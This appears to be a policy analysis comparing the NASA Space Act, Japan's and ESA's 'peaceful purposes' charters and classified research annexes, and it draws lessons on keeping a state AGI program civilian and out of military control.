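The NASA Act does not ban weapons work. Section 102(a) declares a policy that activities in space should be devoted to peaceful purposes, but section 102(b) provides for weapons and military operations, and the Act's definition of space vehicles includes missiles. Section 102(b) bars NASA from directing a weapons program, but nothing stops it from doing research for one that the Defense Department directs. Section 203(b) lets NASA sign contracts with any federal agency.

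Information can also pass between the civilian and military programs. Section 102(c)(6) lists the exchange of useful discoveries with defense agencies, including giving them any of military value, as one of the program's objectives. The program has to serve only "one or more" of eight objectives, so this clause alone does not compel NASA to hand over a particular result. But Section 204(b) requires NASA and the Defense Department to keep each other "fully and currently informed" about their space activities.

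Section 203(b)(6) also lets any federal agency, including the military, give space vehicles to NASA or receive them from it without payment, even if another law would otherwise forbid it. In 1958 this mainly helped NASA, which needed the military's rockets.

Section 203(b)(12) allows military officers to work at NASA on detail, while remaining members of their service. There were 66 of them in 1958, 117 in 1961 and 323 in 1966, according to Erickson. NASA asked for the officers because NACA's staff had little experience of managing large projects. In April 1960 it requested the whole five-man team that managed the Centaur rocket stage, and an Air Force general advised refusing. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, told his staff to keep helping NASA even at some risk to their own programs. One reason he gave was that NASA would be closely associated, "if not eventually combined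 with the military". White later told Congress that he had meant this as a possibility and that the Air Force had no plan to take over NASA. NASA made the officers wear civilian clothes, but their services still controlled their careers.

The liaison committee was also open to military influence. Section 204(d) let a serving officer chair it while keeping his military status, and topped up his military pay to the chairman's salary. The chairman could therefore owe his commission and next promotion to the military, one of the two sides he was supposed to bring together.

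The last opening is section 305(i), which makes NASA a "defense agency" under the law on secret inventions. That law lets defense agencies review patent applications and have the patent office keep an invention secret if publication would harm national security. NASA, a civilian agency with a duty to publish, could therefore keep other people's inventions from being published. This clause was not enough for the secret work NASA later did with intelligence agencies, but it shows that even in 1958 Congress did not consider NASA wholly outside the defense establishment.

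### Which projects moved

NASA opened on October 1, 1958, with NACA's staff and laboratories. The same day, Eisenhower signed *Executive Order 10783* (1958), which transferred Vanguard, lunar probes, scientific satellites and work on very large rockets from the Defense Department to NASA. The order moved $59.2 million from ARPA and $57.8 million from the Air Force to pay for the projects.

Before the Act passed, NACA and the Defense Department had agreed that the military would keep reconnaissance, navigation aids, weapons in space and defenses against enemy spacecraft, while NASA would get scientific satellites and probes. They disagreed over human spaceflight, large rocket engines, and satellites for weather and communications. The Bureau of the Budget read the Act's military exception so narrowly that it thought only one major project for fiscal 1959, the reconnaissance satellite, clearly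 qualified.

Eisenhower also tended to favor NASA. He told the National Security Council in August 1958 that NASA should prove a space project's military usefulness before the Defense Department took it over. A week before NASA opened, he said a project should be in NASA unless it had a definite military purpose. The Act did not require him to put the burden of proof on the Defense Department.

The Act did not say who should run human spaceflight, so the decision depended on President Eisenhower. In July 1958 the Air Force asked for $106.6 million to put a man in orbit by June 1960. *Birth of NASA*, part of NASA's history of its first human spaceflight program, recounts that ARPA's director refused to approve the plan because the president and his advisers saw no valid military role in human spaceflight. Eisenhower gave the mission to NASA in August.

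The hardest fight was over the Army's rocket engineers. NASA's first administrator, Keith Glennan, wanted NASA to have the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Alabama, where Wernher von Braun's team was developing the large Saturn rocket. On October 15, 1958, he told the defense secretary that most of the Alabama agency's effort would soon support NASA. Army Secretary Wilber Brucker replied that Army missile programs needed 85 percent of the two organizations' existing capacity. Both men could have been right, since Glennan was predicting how the Alabama agency's work would change.

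Eisenhower preferred to move the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and von Braun's team to NASA at once, but he let his subordinates compromise. NASA got the laboratory, and the Army kept von Braun's team and promised to carry out NASA's orders. *Executive Order 10793* (National Archives, 1958) moved the laboratory in December, two months after NASA opened, except for work that "relates primarily to military operations and weapon system development programs". It also required NASA to support the Defense Department's military research there, as far as NASA's own programs allowed.

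Von Braun's team eventually moved to NASA, mostly because the military no longer wanted its Saturn rocket. In 1959 York, by then the Defense Department's head of research, concluded that Saturn had no military justification and cost too much. Glennan had learned from his first attempt and insisted that the department make the offer. The transfer took effect on March 14, 1960.

By then the Defense Department had divided its own space projects among the services. The Air Force had the reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites and was responsible for military launch rockets. The Navy had a navigation satellite, and the Army had communications satellites. Creating NASA did not make all space work civilian, and the military program kept growing alongside it.

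### The committee that became a post office

The Civilian-Military Liaison Committee was supposed to keep the two programs informed about each other. Its charter of October 22, 1958, allowed it to study a disagreement only when NASA or the Defense Department asked. Its members could not make decisions for their agencies. William Holaday, the chairman and only full-time member, was a civilian who had directed the Defense Department's missile programs.

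At the committee's January 1959 meeting, the defense secretary's representative and his alternate were both absent, and two of NASA's four members sent deputies. The March agenda had one item. In July Holaday complained that separate offices were making decisions without telling him. He told the Senate that the committee's only function was to exchange mail and that he saw no reason to continue it unless it got something better to do. The committee met for the thirteenth and last time in December 1959.

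The failure was expensive in at least one case. The Air Force was developing a rocket stage called Agena for its reconnaissance satellite and did not tell NASA, for reasons of national security, according to one of Erickson's sources. NASA started its own stage, Vega, with similar performance. Eisenhower was furious when he found out, and NASA canceled Vega in December 1959 at an estimated cost of $16 million. Throughout this time, the Act required NASA and the military to keep each other fully informed, but it set no penalty for failing to do so, and the liaison committee could not enforce the requirement.

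In 1960 NASA and the department replaced the committee with the Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board. NASA's deputy administrator and the department's director of research co-chaired the board, so the people who reached an agreement could also carry it out. Six panels dealt with subjects such as launch vehicles. The board worked much better than the committee had, and the two agencies signed scores of agreements on sharing staff, services and facilities. But helping military and civilian officials cooperate more smoothly does not protect the civilian side from military influence.

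The Space Council did little under Eisenhower, who had accepted it to get the law passed. He declined to appoint its executive secretary or a full-time staff, and it met eight times, the last in January 1960. That month he asked Congress to abolish the council and the liaison committee and to delete the military exception, arguing that other laws already gave the Defense Department all the authority it needed. The House passed a revised bill in June, but Johnson would not let the Senate consider it. He argued in the Congressional Record that changing the Act that session could restrict the next president's freedom of action. After the election Congress made the vice president, by then Johnson, the council's chairman. Richard Nixon abolished the council in 1973, and later presidents revived it under a shorter name.

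### The Act rewritten for an AGI agency

Suppose that Congress copied the Act's main clauses for a state AGI program and changed only the subject. The result might read like this:

1. A civilian agency shall direct the government's work on general-purpose AI.
2. Activities peculiar to or primarily associated with weapons, military operations or national defense, including the research that defense requires, shall belong to the Defense Department.
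3. The president shall decide which agency is responsible for an activity, and that decision shall be final.
4. The agency's head and deputy shall come from civilian life and hold no other job.
5. The agency and the department shall keep each other fully informed, and either may give the other its models free of charge.

The fourth clause, the ban on a second job, would do some good because Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, would have to give up his intelligence post to run the agency. The words "civilian life" would not exclude him, since he is a civilian. A drafter who wanted to keep security agency officials out of the top job would have to name those agencies and add a waiting period.

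The second clause is the hard one to apply because it doesn't specify how to measure "primarily." A program might spend 98 percent of its computing power on training a general model and 2 percent on adapting the model to pick targets, while civilian agencies send 90 percent of the requests and the Defense Department provides 60 percent of the money. That program is civilian if "primarily" refers to computing power or requests, but military if it refers to money. A lawyer could also argue that one use in war matters more than a million uses in tax offices, and the 1958 wording gives no reason to reject that argument.

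Section 102(b) applies to activities, which helps a little because the agency could treat training and adaptation as separate activities and give only adaptation to the Defense Department. In 1958 this division worked fairly well because a reconnaissance satellite and a lunar probe were different machines, even when similar rockets launched them. But Eilene Galloway, who advised Congress on the bill, warned at the time that satellites themselves were practically indivisible between military and civilian uses. With AI, the department would need the trained model before it could adapt anything, so most of what it wanted would come from the civilian training work.

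The words about defense research could also move the training itself to the defense department. If officials believe that AGI will decide the balance of military power, then training it is research that defense requires. The dispute between Brucker and Glennan would recur, but with the incentives reversed. The Army lost von Braun's team after the Defense Department decided that it had no use for his largest rocket. A defense department would be very unlikely to decide that it had no use for AGI. A model that looked mainly civilian during training could also look mainly military once it proved able to break into foreign networks.

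This makes the president's decision more important than the definition. Eisenhower required a definite military purpose before he took a project away from NASA. Another president could presume that any powerful model is a defense asset and assign its training to the Pentagon under the same wording, and under the third clause nobody could appeal that decision.

The fifth clause would need the most rewriting. In 1958, NASA no longer had a rocket once it gave it away, which limited how much it would share. Model weights can be copied and shared without being given up, so a clause meant to save money on hardware would become a standing permission to share the whole product. The duty to keep the department fully informed would also cover the training methods, which the department could use to build its own model.

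A law could fix some of this by dropping the Space Act's phrase "primarily associated with" and leaving the Defense Department only activities that have no civilian use. General training would then stay civilian no matter who paid for it. The law could also list particular military tasks, such as selecting targets, and require separate approval for each copy of the weights. The department would fight such a law, as it did in 1958, and might ask for its own training program instead.

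Congress could also limit the president's power to reassign the work. Section 302 of the NASA Act is a partial model. Under it, transfers of units into NASA after 1958 had to wait 60 days while Congress considered whether to object. An AGI law could apply a waiting period to transfers from the civilian agency to the military. The 1958 act let Congress block a transfer by a resolution that the president did not sign. The Justice Department doubted at the time that this was constitutional, and the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in 1983. An AGI law would therefore have to prevent a transfer to the military from taking effect until Congress passed a law approving it.

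## Charters that limit a program to peaceful purposes: Japan and the European Space Agency

The Space Act declared that space activities should serve peaceful purposes, but it left NASA free to help with weapons research. Japan and the European Space Agency (ESA), an intergovernmental body that now has 23 member states, went further and limited their whole programs to "exclusively peaceful purposes". For years, officials in both places took this to mean no military work at all. Both programs now do some military work. Japan passed a law in 2008 to permit it, while ESA reinterpreted its clause without changing the wording.

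### One phrase, two readings

Under the non-military reading, peaceful purposes exclude everything armed forces do, even unarmed work such as photographing another country's missile sites or relaying orders to ships. The non-aggressive reading follows the United Nations Charter, which forbids the threat or use of force against other countries but preserves the right of self-defense. This reading allows spy satellites, military communications and missile warning, and *The Shifting Sands of Space Security* (Blount, 2019) points out that it also allows defensive weapons.

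The choice of reading determines whether the clause has any effect of its own. The UN Charter already prohibits nearly every country from committing aggression, so a program that rules out only aggression promises little more than to obey existing law. Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, objects that the non-aggressive reading leaves the principle formally in force but without substance. Under that reading, a defense ministry could be a civilian program's largest customer, whereas the non-military reading would bar it from using the program at all.

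The United States started with the stricter reading. In January 1957, months before Sputnik, it proposed at the United Nations that international inspection be a first step toward reserving space for peaceful and scientific purposes. A year later, Eisenhower suggested to the Soviet premier that both countries stop testing military missiles in space. The Soviet Union also proposed a ban on military uses, but only if the United States gave up its foreign bases. According to Persoz, all the main participants in these talks used "peaceful" to mean non-military, and by 1964 ten delegations had called for a binding rule covering the whole of space. One of them, the United Arab Republic, spoke for the Non-Aligned Movement, which added the support of 47 countries.

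The United States gave up the non-military reading of "peaceful" once officials understood how much surveillance satellites could reveal about Soviet weapons. Blount adds that the Soviet Union kept to that reading until it had comparable technology.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not settle what "peaceful purposes" means. Its preamble mentions peaceful purposes in general, but its binding text uses the phrase only for the moon and other celestial bodies, where it also specifically forbids military bases, weapons tests and military maneuvers. For satellites in orbit, most recent scholars accept that "peaceful" means non-aggressive, because states have long acted on that reading. Blount thinks Cold War practice added to this meaning, since the superpowers mostly refrained from putting weapons in space, but that the addition has been eroding since China tested an anti-satellite weapon in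 2007. Mosteshar (2004) rejects the non-aggressive reading and argues that any military use will weaken space law and give countries outside the treaties less reason to join.

### Japan's resolution of 1969

Japan applied the non-military reading of "peaceful" to everything it did in space. Its parliament, the Diet, unanimously adopted a resolution on the subject in May 1969, according to Tansa's *Diet resolution limiting space to peaceful uses an "obstacle for business"* (2025). In the translation given by Suzuki (2007), in *Space*, the country's development and use of satellites and rockets "shall be confined to exclusively peaceful purposes". The resolution lists aims such as science, human welfare, industrial technology and international cooperation, but it does not define "peaceful" or mention the armed forces.

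The strict meaning of "peaceful" came from the Diet debate. Members wanted to treat space like nuclear technology, which Japan had restricted to civilian use after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The same government agency was in charge of both. The nuclear restriction barred the military from any administrative, financial or political part in development or operation. The Diet left this rule out of the text, although it is much more exact than the word "peaceful".

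The Diet resolution was not a statute, so nobody could enforce it in court. Its force was political, because a cabinet that defied a unanimous vote would still need the same parliament to approve its budget. According to NIDS, the Defense Ministry's research institute, the 1969 law that created the National Space Development Agency also restricted the agency to peaceful purposes, and Diet resolutions and government statements then defined those purposes as non-military. A later government could therefore revise that definition without passing a law.

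While the limit lasted, the Self-Defense Forces, as Japan calls its military, could not develop their own satellites, according to ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan’s Space Strategy*. Japan could keep its space program civilian partly because it could rely on the American military's. Suzuki notes that the alliance with the United States already supplied communications and intelligence from space. The Self-Defense Forces also had little need for long-distance links, because the government interpreted the constitution as keeping them at home.

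### Satellites in general use

In 1985 Japan's navy, the Maritime Self-Defense Force, bought equipment to receive information from FLEETSAT, a US Navy satellite. On February 6 the government maintained before the lower house's budget committee that "peaceful" meant non-military and that the Self-Defense Forces could not have satellites for lethal or destructive purposes. But it argued, according to ISDP, that the resolution did not restrict their use of general satellites such as Inmarsat and Intelsat, which carried civilian communications.

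Critics saw this as an excuse. *Transformation of Japanese Space Policy* calls the argument the "generalization theory" and says the militarization of Japan's space activity began with it. The theory covered satellites that civilians commonly used and any satellite with equivalent capabilities. Only the second part could justify FLEETSAT, which belonged to a foreign navy.

The government had kept the word "non-military" but changed what counted as military. Its new test also loosened without any further decision, since every improvement in commercial satellites expanded what the Self-Defense Forces could use. Such a test would offer almost no protection against military use of AI, because once companies sell a capable general-purpose model to the public, a military could claim that any government model of similar ability is also in general use.

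Japan stretched the 1969 resolution further after North Korea fired a Taepodong missile over the country in August 1998. The public demanded protection, and the government immediately decided to build reconnaissance satellites, which it called "information-gathering satellites". NTI's *Japan's Space Law Revision* describes this as a reinterpretation of the resolution.

Suzuki writes that a 1990 trade agreement with the United States nearly exposed the fiction. The agreement required Japan to open its purchases of civilian satellites to foreign bidders, unless the satellites were for research and development. American companies could therefore compete to build the new satellites if they were civilian, but calling them military to avoid the bidding would violate the resolution. The government put them under the Cabinet Secretariat, a small office with intelligence and crisis management duties,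 and designated them "crisis management satellites" with both civilian and military purposes. The Japan Defense Agency, which later became the Defense Ministry, was the main user but had no official part in the program.

This arrangement had other drawbacks. The government limited the resolution of the satellites' images to that of commercial satellites, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Limiting the military application of the Basic Space Law*. Responsibility was also unclear. In 2003 a rocket carrying two of the satellites failed, and the public blamed Takeo Kawamura, the minister of education and science, whose ministry supervised the rocket but not the satellite program. The defense agency was not allowed to take part, and the Cabinet Secretariat had too few people to oversee the work. The experience convinced Kawamura that Japan needed a new space policy.

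### The Basic Space Law of 2008

After leaving office in September 2004, Kawamura formed a study group of politicians from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, including vice ministers from the defense agency and the foreign ministry. The group met ten times. Its October 2005 report called for a space minister and for using space in foreign and security policy, and it urged politicians to discuss changing the 1969 resolution. Kawamura then took the plan to his party instead of the government because he needed Diet members' support to revise a Diet resolution.

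Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, also wanted the change. In June 2006 it called the resolution an obstacle and complained that the general-use rule might have kept the reconnaissance satellites from reaching their potential. On missions in Iraq and the Indian Ocean, the armed forces had found that they lacked their own satellite communications and imagery.

After Japan joined missile defense in 2003, supporters of a new law also used the country's pacifist constitution to argue for military early warning satellites. Under the constitution as the government then understood it, Japan could shoot down missiles aimed at itself but not missiles aimed at the United States. Supporters argued that if Japan relied entirely on American warning data, it might hit the wrong missile and violate its constitution, so it needed its own satellites.

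The Space Review attributes the law to two shocks, North Korea's missile launches in 2006 and China's destruction of a satellite in 2007. The launches probably mattered more, since Suzuki reports that Japanese opinion moved quickly after them but that the government's reaction to the Chinese test was moderate. Kawamura had started his campaign before either event, so the shocks helped an existing plan win votes.

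Kawamura's committee submitted a draft to the Diet on June 20, 2007. The Liberal Democratic Party, its partner New Komeito and the opposition Democratic Party backed the final bill. The Diet enacted it on May 21, 2008, and it took effect on August 27, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Basic Space Law* (2008).

The new text adopts the non-aggressive reading by reference. Japanese Law Translation's *Basic Space Act* (2008) does not contain the word "non-aggressive" or mention the 1969 resolution, but Article 2, "Peaceful Use of Outer Space", requires Japan to follow the Outer Space Treaty, which allows military satellites in orbit. The article also requires Japan to follow other international agreements and "the pacifist principles of the Constitution of Japan". Article 3 adds national security to the aims of space development, and Article 14 requires the government to take "necessary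 measures" to promote space activities that contribute to it.

Suzuki, who favored the draft, acknowledged that Article 14 was general enough to be read as permitting aggressive uses. He relied on Article 2 to prevent that. But one of the limits in Article 2 is the constitution, and the cabinet decides much of what the constitution means in practice. In 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted the constitution to allow Japan to defend an ally in some circumstances, again without changing the text. This also loosened the space law's limit without an amendment to the space law.

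Tansa reports that the Diet deliberated on the bill for only four hours, which left opponents little time to make their case. A year later, The Japan Times' *Basic plan on space* (2009) complained that the law had passed without enough public debate. In Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use*, Sunao Tsuboi, a leader of the national organization of atomic bomb survivors, objected that the definition of "nonaggression" was vague and that anyone could justify military use by calling it security. He had reason to worry about vague words, given how the general-use test had grown since 1985. Aerospace Corporation (2020) questions the common view that the law was a sudden break, and the earlier exceptions support that doubt.

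### The space agency's own law, and what followed

After the 2008 Basic Space Law passed, the founding law of the space agency, by then called the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA), still limited it to peaceful purposes in the old sense of non-military. The Basic Space Law required the government to review JAXA's purposes within about a year, but the change took four. In June 2012 the Diet replaced the limit in JAXA's law with a reference to Article 2 of the Basic Space Law. The Democratic Party, which had backed the 2008 bill in opposition, was in government by then. A charter restriction evidently takes longer to remove when it appears in two laws, even if the main parties agree.

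Military space work grew steadily. The Defense Ministry's 2009 budget was the first to include money for space, 15.8 billion yen. The draft space plan that year called for a fourth reconnaissance satellite and for sensors that could detect missile launches. In 2017 Japan launched its first satellite built for military communications, and in 2020 the air force set up a space operations squadron. JAXA has also worked directly for the Defense Ministry. The agency's Earth observation satellite ALOS-3 carried an experimental military sensor for spotting missiles, but was lost in a launch failure in 2023.

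By 2026 the Self-Defense Forces had three communications satellites in orbit, and the government was planning to rename the air force the Air and Space Self-Defense Force. Japan still describes its military use of space as defensive. JAXA remains a civilian agency that mostly does civilian work. The law lets the Defense Ministry use JAXA's skills but has not put the ministry in charge of the agency.

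### ESA's clause and the satellites that tested it

The idea of keeping the military out of European space research is older than ESA. The physicist Edoardo Amaldi promoted a European space organization in 1958 and 1959. He wanted only scientists and engineers to control its programs, according to a history published by ESA. Amaldi was also a founder of CERN, whose convention rules out work for military requirements.

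The convention that created ESA, which governments signed on May 30, 1975, has a less specific rule. Under Article II, the agency's purpose is to promote cooperation in space research, technology and applications "for exclusively peaceful purposes", but the article does not define that phrase. The preamble states the same idea twice.

A June 2002 ESA article, carried by SpaceNews, contains both readings of "peaceful purposes". Antonio Rodotà, ESA's director general, promised to contribute to European security but not to start military programs, and according to the article, ESA's convention "rules out any military activity". A few lines later, Jean-Pol Poncelet, the director of strategy and a former Belgian defense minister, said the phrase no longer had the meaning that the founders intended during the Cold War and "basically comes down to 'non-aggressive'".

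Asked whether ESA should amend the convention, Poncelet replied, "Certainly not." He said it was enough for everyone to interpret it in the same way. He pointed out that no member state had objected when Europe's Ariane rocket launched military satellites, and that ESA's technical center had even tested Helios, a French-led spy satellite. These examples were weak support for a new interpretation, because launching or testing a customer's satellite is a service and doesn't imply that ESA could develop a military system itself. But each service that passed without objection made the next one easier to defend.

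Funding from the European Union pushed in the same direction. A framework agreement between ESA and the EU took effect in 2004, and by 2024 the EU supplied 23.4 percent of ESA's €7.8 billion budget, according to Sacchi (2024). ESA develops two large systems for the EU, the Galileo navigation system and the Copernicus Earth observation program. In 2002 ESA described Galileo as "a complete civil system", but Galileo now has an encrypted Public Regulated Service for government-approved users, who can include armed forces. Copernicus was originally called Global Monitoring for Environment and Security, a name that already included a security purpose.

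ESA also worked with the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military capabilities. Their joint projects included one on cyber threats to space systems that support military operations. Sacchi explains that ESA justified such work as "defence for space", meaning the protection of satellites, as distinct from "space for defence", meaning their use in military activities. ESA could have used this distinction to set a fairly clear limit on its military work.

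### What the ministers decided in Bremen

In June 2025 ESA's council passed a resolution that enabled a new program, European Resilience from Space. Josef Aschbacher, the director general, described its aims in an October speech, *ESA Director General address, Brussels 28 October*. The program would give "security and defence users" navigation, secure communications, and intelligence and surveillance images, with new images of a location in under 30 minutes. Governments would keep control of their own satellites and share spare capacity. Although the program plainly serves defense, Aschbacher told the audience that "no new legal or international agreements are required" and cited Galileo and Copernicus as earlier security work.

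Ministers meeting in Bremen on November 26 and 27, 2025, approved a resolution stating that ESA's framework provides the "credentials and tools" for developing space systems "for security and defence", according to slides in ESA's *Press Conference*. ESA (2025) announced a clear mandate for "non-aggressive defence purposes" and called it a historic change.

The governments committed a record €22.3 billion to ESA. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new ‘non-aggressive’ space security initiative* (2025) puts the resilience program at €1.35 billion, or about 6 percent of that. Before the meeting, European Spaceflight's *ESA Proposes €1B Budget to Align European Space Capabilities for Defence* had reported an expected €1 billion. The €1.35 billion is not final, since Space War calls it an estimate and ministers left the program open to further pledges for another year.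 Parsonson, in *Europe in Space*, reports a firmer figure for the program's Earth observation element, for which governments pledged €166.63 million against a target of €100 million.

Human and robotic exploration, which has little military use, received just over €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion that ESA had sought. Parsonson worries that defense will crowd it out. The Bremen figures are consistent with that but do not prove it, because members could have contributed less for other reasons, including uncertainty about NASA's plans. The science program is safer because every member has to contribute to it. That requirement protects science better than the word "peaceful" in ESA's charter, which permits civilian work but does not guarantee funding for it.

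ESA has since reorganized around its new mandate. In January 2026 it appointed a head for a new directorate that combines resilience, navigation and connectivity. The directorate follows the security and defense priorities of ESA's members and the EU. ESA has also signed a letter of intent with Poland on a possible center for security and dual-use technology.

### Who accepts the new reading

Poland was a leading supporter of the resilience program, according to TVP World's *ESA launches Resilience from Space security initiative*. According to The Space Review, an official of Luxembourg's space agency told a conference in Bremen that security and European independence were now driving decisions, which he called a "paradigm shift". Because the program is optional, a government with doubts could decline to pay without asking the others to rule on Article II. Its silence is therefore weak evidence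 that it agrees with the new reading.

Lawyers who accept the reading rely mainly on practice. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer in London, told Parsonson that ESA has understood "peaceful purposes" broadly for at least 20 years and that members showed they agreed by voting for programs with defense elements. Ferrazzani (2016) argues in *The European Space Agency as a European Institution* that interpreters should read the clause alongside the UN Charter, the Outer Space Treaty and customary law. None of these bans all military activity in orbit, so this approach favors the non-aggressive reading.

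Persoz's objection concerns how to interpret space law in general. The Vienna Convention, the main treaty on how to interpret treaties, gives weight to what states do after signing a treaty, but also to the ordinary meaning of its words in context. Persoz argues that later practice should count for less in security matters, because fear of rivals drives it and powerful states shape it. Otherwise governments can remove a limit on themselves by ignoring it for long enough.

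ESA told Parsonson that it and its members had "consistently" interpreted the phrase as prohibiting only aggressive activities. That is hard to believe, because ESA wrote in a 2002 article that the convention ruled out any military activity, and in 2025 it announced the defense mandate as a historic change. Still, ESA's current legal position is probably strong. Only member states and the agency can take disputes over the convention's meaning to arbitration. If they all accept the new reading, nobody else can bring a case, including the scientists who joined ESA because it was civilian.

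### A new law and an old text compared

| Change | Text that changed | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1985: use of general satellites | None | The cabinet |
| Japan, 1998: reconnaissance satellites | None | The cabinet, and the Diet for the money |
| Japan, 2008: Basic Space Law | A new statute | The Diet |
| Japan, 2012: JAXA's purposes | The agency's founding law | The Diet |
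| ESA, 2002: "non-aggressive" reading | None | No formal decision |
| ESA, 2025: defense mandate | A new resolution under the same convention | Ministers, and each government for its own pledge |

Reinterpreting a charter can take longer than passing a new law. Kawamura went from a study group to a law in less than four years, while ESA took 23 years to go from Poncelet's remark to an open defense mandate. But reinterpretation makes the last step quick. Once ESA's members were used to the looser reading, a defense program went from an enabling resolution to funding in under six months. In Japan, by contrast, JAXA's separate law kept the old limit in place for four more years after the decision.

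Japan's legislation was easier for the public to see than the change at ESA. A bill has a date, an author and a recorded vote, and newspapers and survivors' groups could object to particular words, even if the debate was short. Nobody can give an exact date for ESA's change, and Article II of its convention stayed the same from 1975 to 2025. Japan's changes in 1985 and 1998 were nearly as hard to notice, which suggests that visibility depends on the method of change rather than the country.

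The two paths differ most in whose consent they require. The 2008 law needed a parliamentary majority and won support from the largest opposition party. An amendment to ESA's convention would need acceptance by every member state, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, which are militarily neutral. Any one of them could have blocked it, and their parliaments would have had a chance to ask what "defense" covered. Leaving the text alone, as Poncelet advised, avoided that risk. Officials have a strong reason to reinterpret a rule that is very hard to amend, so the unanimity requirement did much more to preserve Article II's wording than to keep its meaning from changing.

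### Wording that is harder to reinterpret

The word "exclusively" means that all of a program's purposes must be peaceful, but it leaves open what "peaceful" means. *Peaceful Purposes*, from the International Institute of Space Law (IISL), observes that the word even adds to the ambiguity in the Outer Space Treaty. There, "exclusively" comes with a list of military activities forbidden on the moon, and readers disagree about what the phrase implies elsewhere. ESA's founders used nearly the same phrase without such a list.

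The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a better model. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, maneuvers and weapons tests, but allows soldiers to support scientific research. Because the ban covers all military measures, a government could not justify a base there by arguing that it is defensive and therefore peaceful. The EU's civil-only research rule had some of the same strength, since "civil applications" was specific enough that lawmakers had to amend the rule openly to admit dual-use companies.

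A charter for a state AGI program could go further and restrict users as well as purposes. For example:

> The program shall not work for, take money from, or give access to its models to any armed force, defense ministry or intelligence agency, even if similar products are sold to the public.

The first part would have covered Japan's reconnaissance satellites, which the Cabinet Secretariat owned but the defense agency used most. The ban on money would stop a defense ministry from funding a civilian project in return for influence over it. The last words would close the general-use exception of 1985. Drafters would also have to cover contractors and other agencies that pass results on, or one of them would take over the Cabinet Secretariat's role.

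Who interprets the clause also matters. Japan's cabinet and ESA's members both interpreted limits on themselves, and both had reasons to want looser ones. A charter could instead have a court interpret the clause and allow people outside the government, such as the program's own scientists, to bring a case. A legislature could still repeal the clause, as the Diet could have done however the 1969 clause was worded, but it would have to do so openly.

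A strict clause can also fail because it leaves no lawful way to meet a real need. In 1998 Japan's government believed it had to watch North Korea's missiles, and it stretched a definition instead of asking the Diet for an exception. It ended up with weakened satellites that no ministry properly controlled. A better charter might let a large majority of the legislature approve one named military use for a few years, after a public debate. The exception would expire unless renewed, and the general rule would keep its meaning for everything else. For an AGI program, the exception would have to cover only a service that the civilian agency runs on its own machines, because a copy of the model given to the military would still work after the permission expired.

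## Separate classified units inside or beside a civilian program

A classified annex has its own staff, budget, security clearances and premises, so that the rest of the program can stay open and civilian. It gives defense work a lawful place, which leaves officials less reason to stretch a charter the way Japanese officials did. Supporters say the annex protects the open side, while critics say it gives the military a permanent foothold.

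### What crosses the boundary

No classified unit is completely sealed off from the civilian program, because it would then gain nothing from that program. In a state AGI program, at least six things could pass between the classified unit and the civilian side.

| What crosses | Into the annex | Back to the civilian side |
|---|---|---|
| People | Researchers who get clearances | Researchers who may not discuss what they did |
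| Money | Shared overhead | Defense payments for joint facilities |
| Computing power | Spare chips, or a whole machine | Time on defense machines |
| Research results | Everything published, and much that isn't | Whatever security reviewers release |
| Model weights | Copies of each new model | Very little |
| Tasks | Requests for technical help | Requests to train particular abilities |

Secrecy rules let more of this traffic flow from the civilian program to the annex than back. In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation described a rule for classified computer systems under which users may read files at or below their own security level but write only to files at or above it. The limit on writing prevents someone from copying a secret into an open file. Under this rule, an annex could take every new civilian model and train it further on secret data. It could not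 send the altered weights back, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data. The annex would therefore always have a model at least as good as the civilian one.

A classified annex can pass tasks to the civilian program without passing any files. If the annex asks for a model that is better at finding software flaws, civilian staff might train one without ever learning what it is for.

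### Divestment: MIT and the Draper Laboratory

The most complete way to separate a defense unit is to divest it. In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran two large laboratories that depended mainly on government contracts. The Instrumentation Laboratory, beside the campus, designed guidance systems for Apollo and for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT had founded in 1951 to work on air defense, had its own site in suburban Lexington.

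Students and some faculty, angry about the Vietnam War, demanded an end to weapons work. A panel under William Pounds, the dean of MIT's management school, advised keeping both laboratories and moving them toward civilian research. Civilian sponsors on that scale were hard to find. In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, and in July 1973 the laboratory became an independent nonprofit. MIT kept Lincoln, arguing that the laboratory researched new technology and did not develop weapons for deployment.

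Divestment ended MIT's responsibility for Draper's work, but the work continued, and Draper went on to design the guidance for the Trident missile. Divestment also helped keep the campus open, and a faculty committee that reviewed the policy in 2002 advised against allowing any classified research there. The committee suggested that researchers who needed access to classified information use off-campus sites such as Lincoln, so MIT still relied partly on separate sites to keep its campus open.

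### Sister laboratories: Berkeley and Livermore

The University of California put its weapons work about 40 miles from its open laboratory. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos needed competition in developing the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, and in September 1952 Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley opened a branch at a former naval air station in Livermore. The university managed both sites under government contract.

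Livermore remained a branch of the Berkeley laboratory until 1971, when the University of California made it a separate laboratory after years of campus protest. The Berkeley laboratory now does no classified research. This division has lasted half a century, helped by the distance between the two laboratories and the difference in their work. Two AI laboratories that shared a model would not have that difference in work.

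The university had more trouble justifying its own role. In 1989 a faculty committee recommended phasing out university management of the weapons laboratories, but the regents renewed the contracts. Critics had long complained that the university lent its name to weapons work it barely supervised. A civilian body that formally manages an annex can end up in the same position, because most of its members lack the clearances to see what the annex does.

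### A semi-autonomous agency: the NNSA

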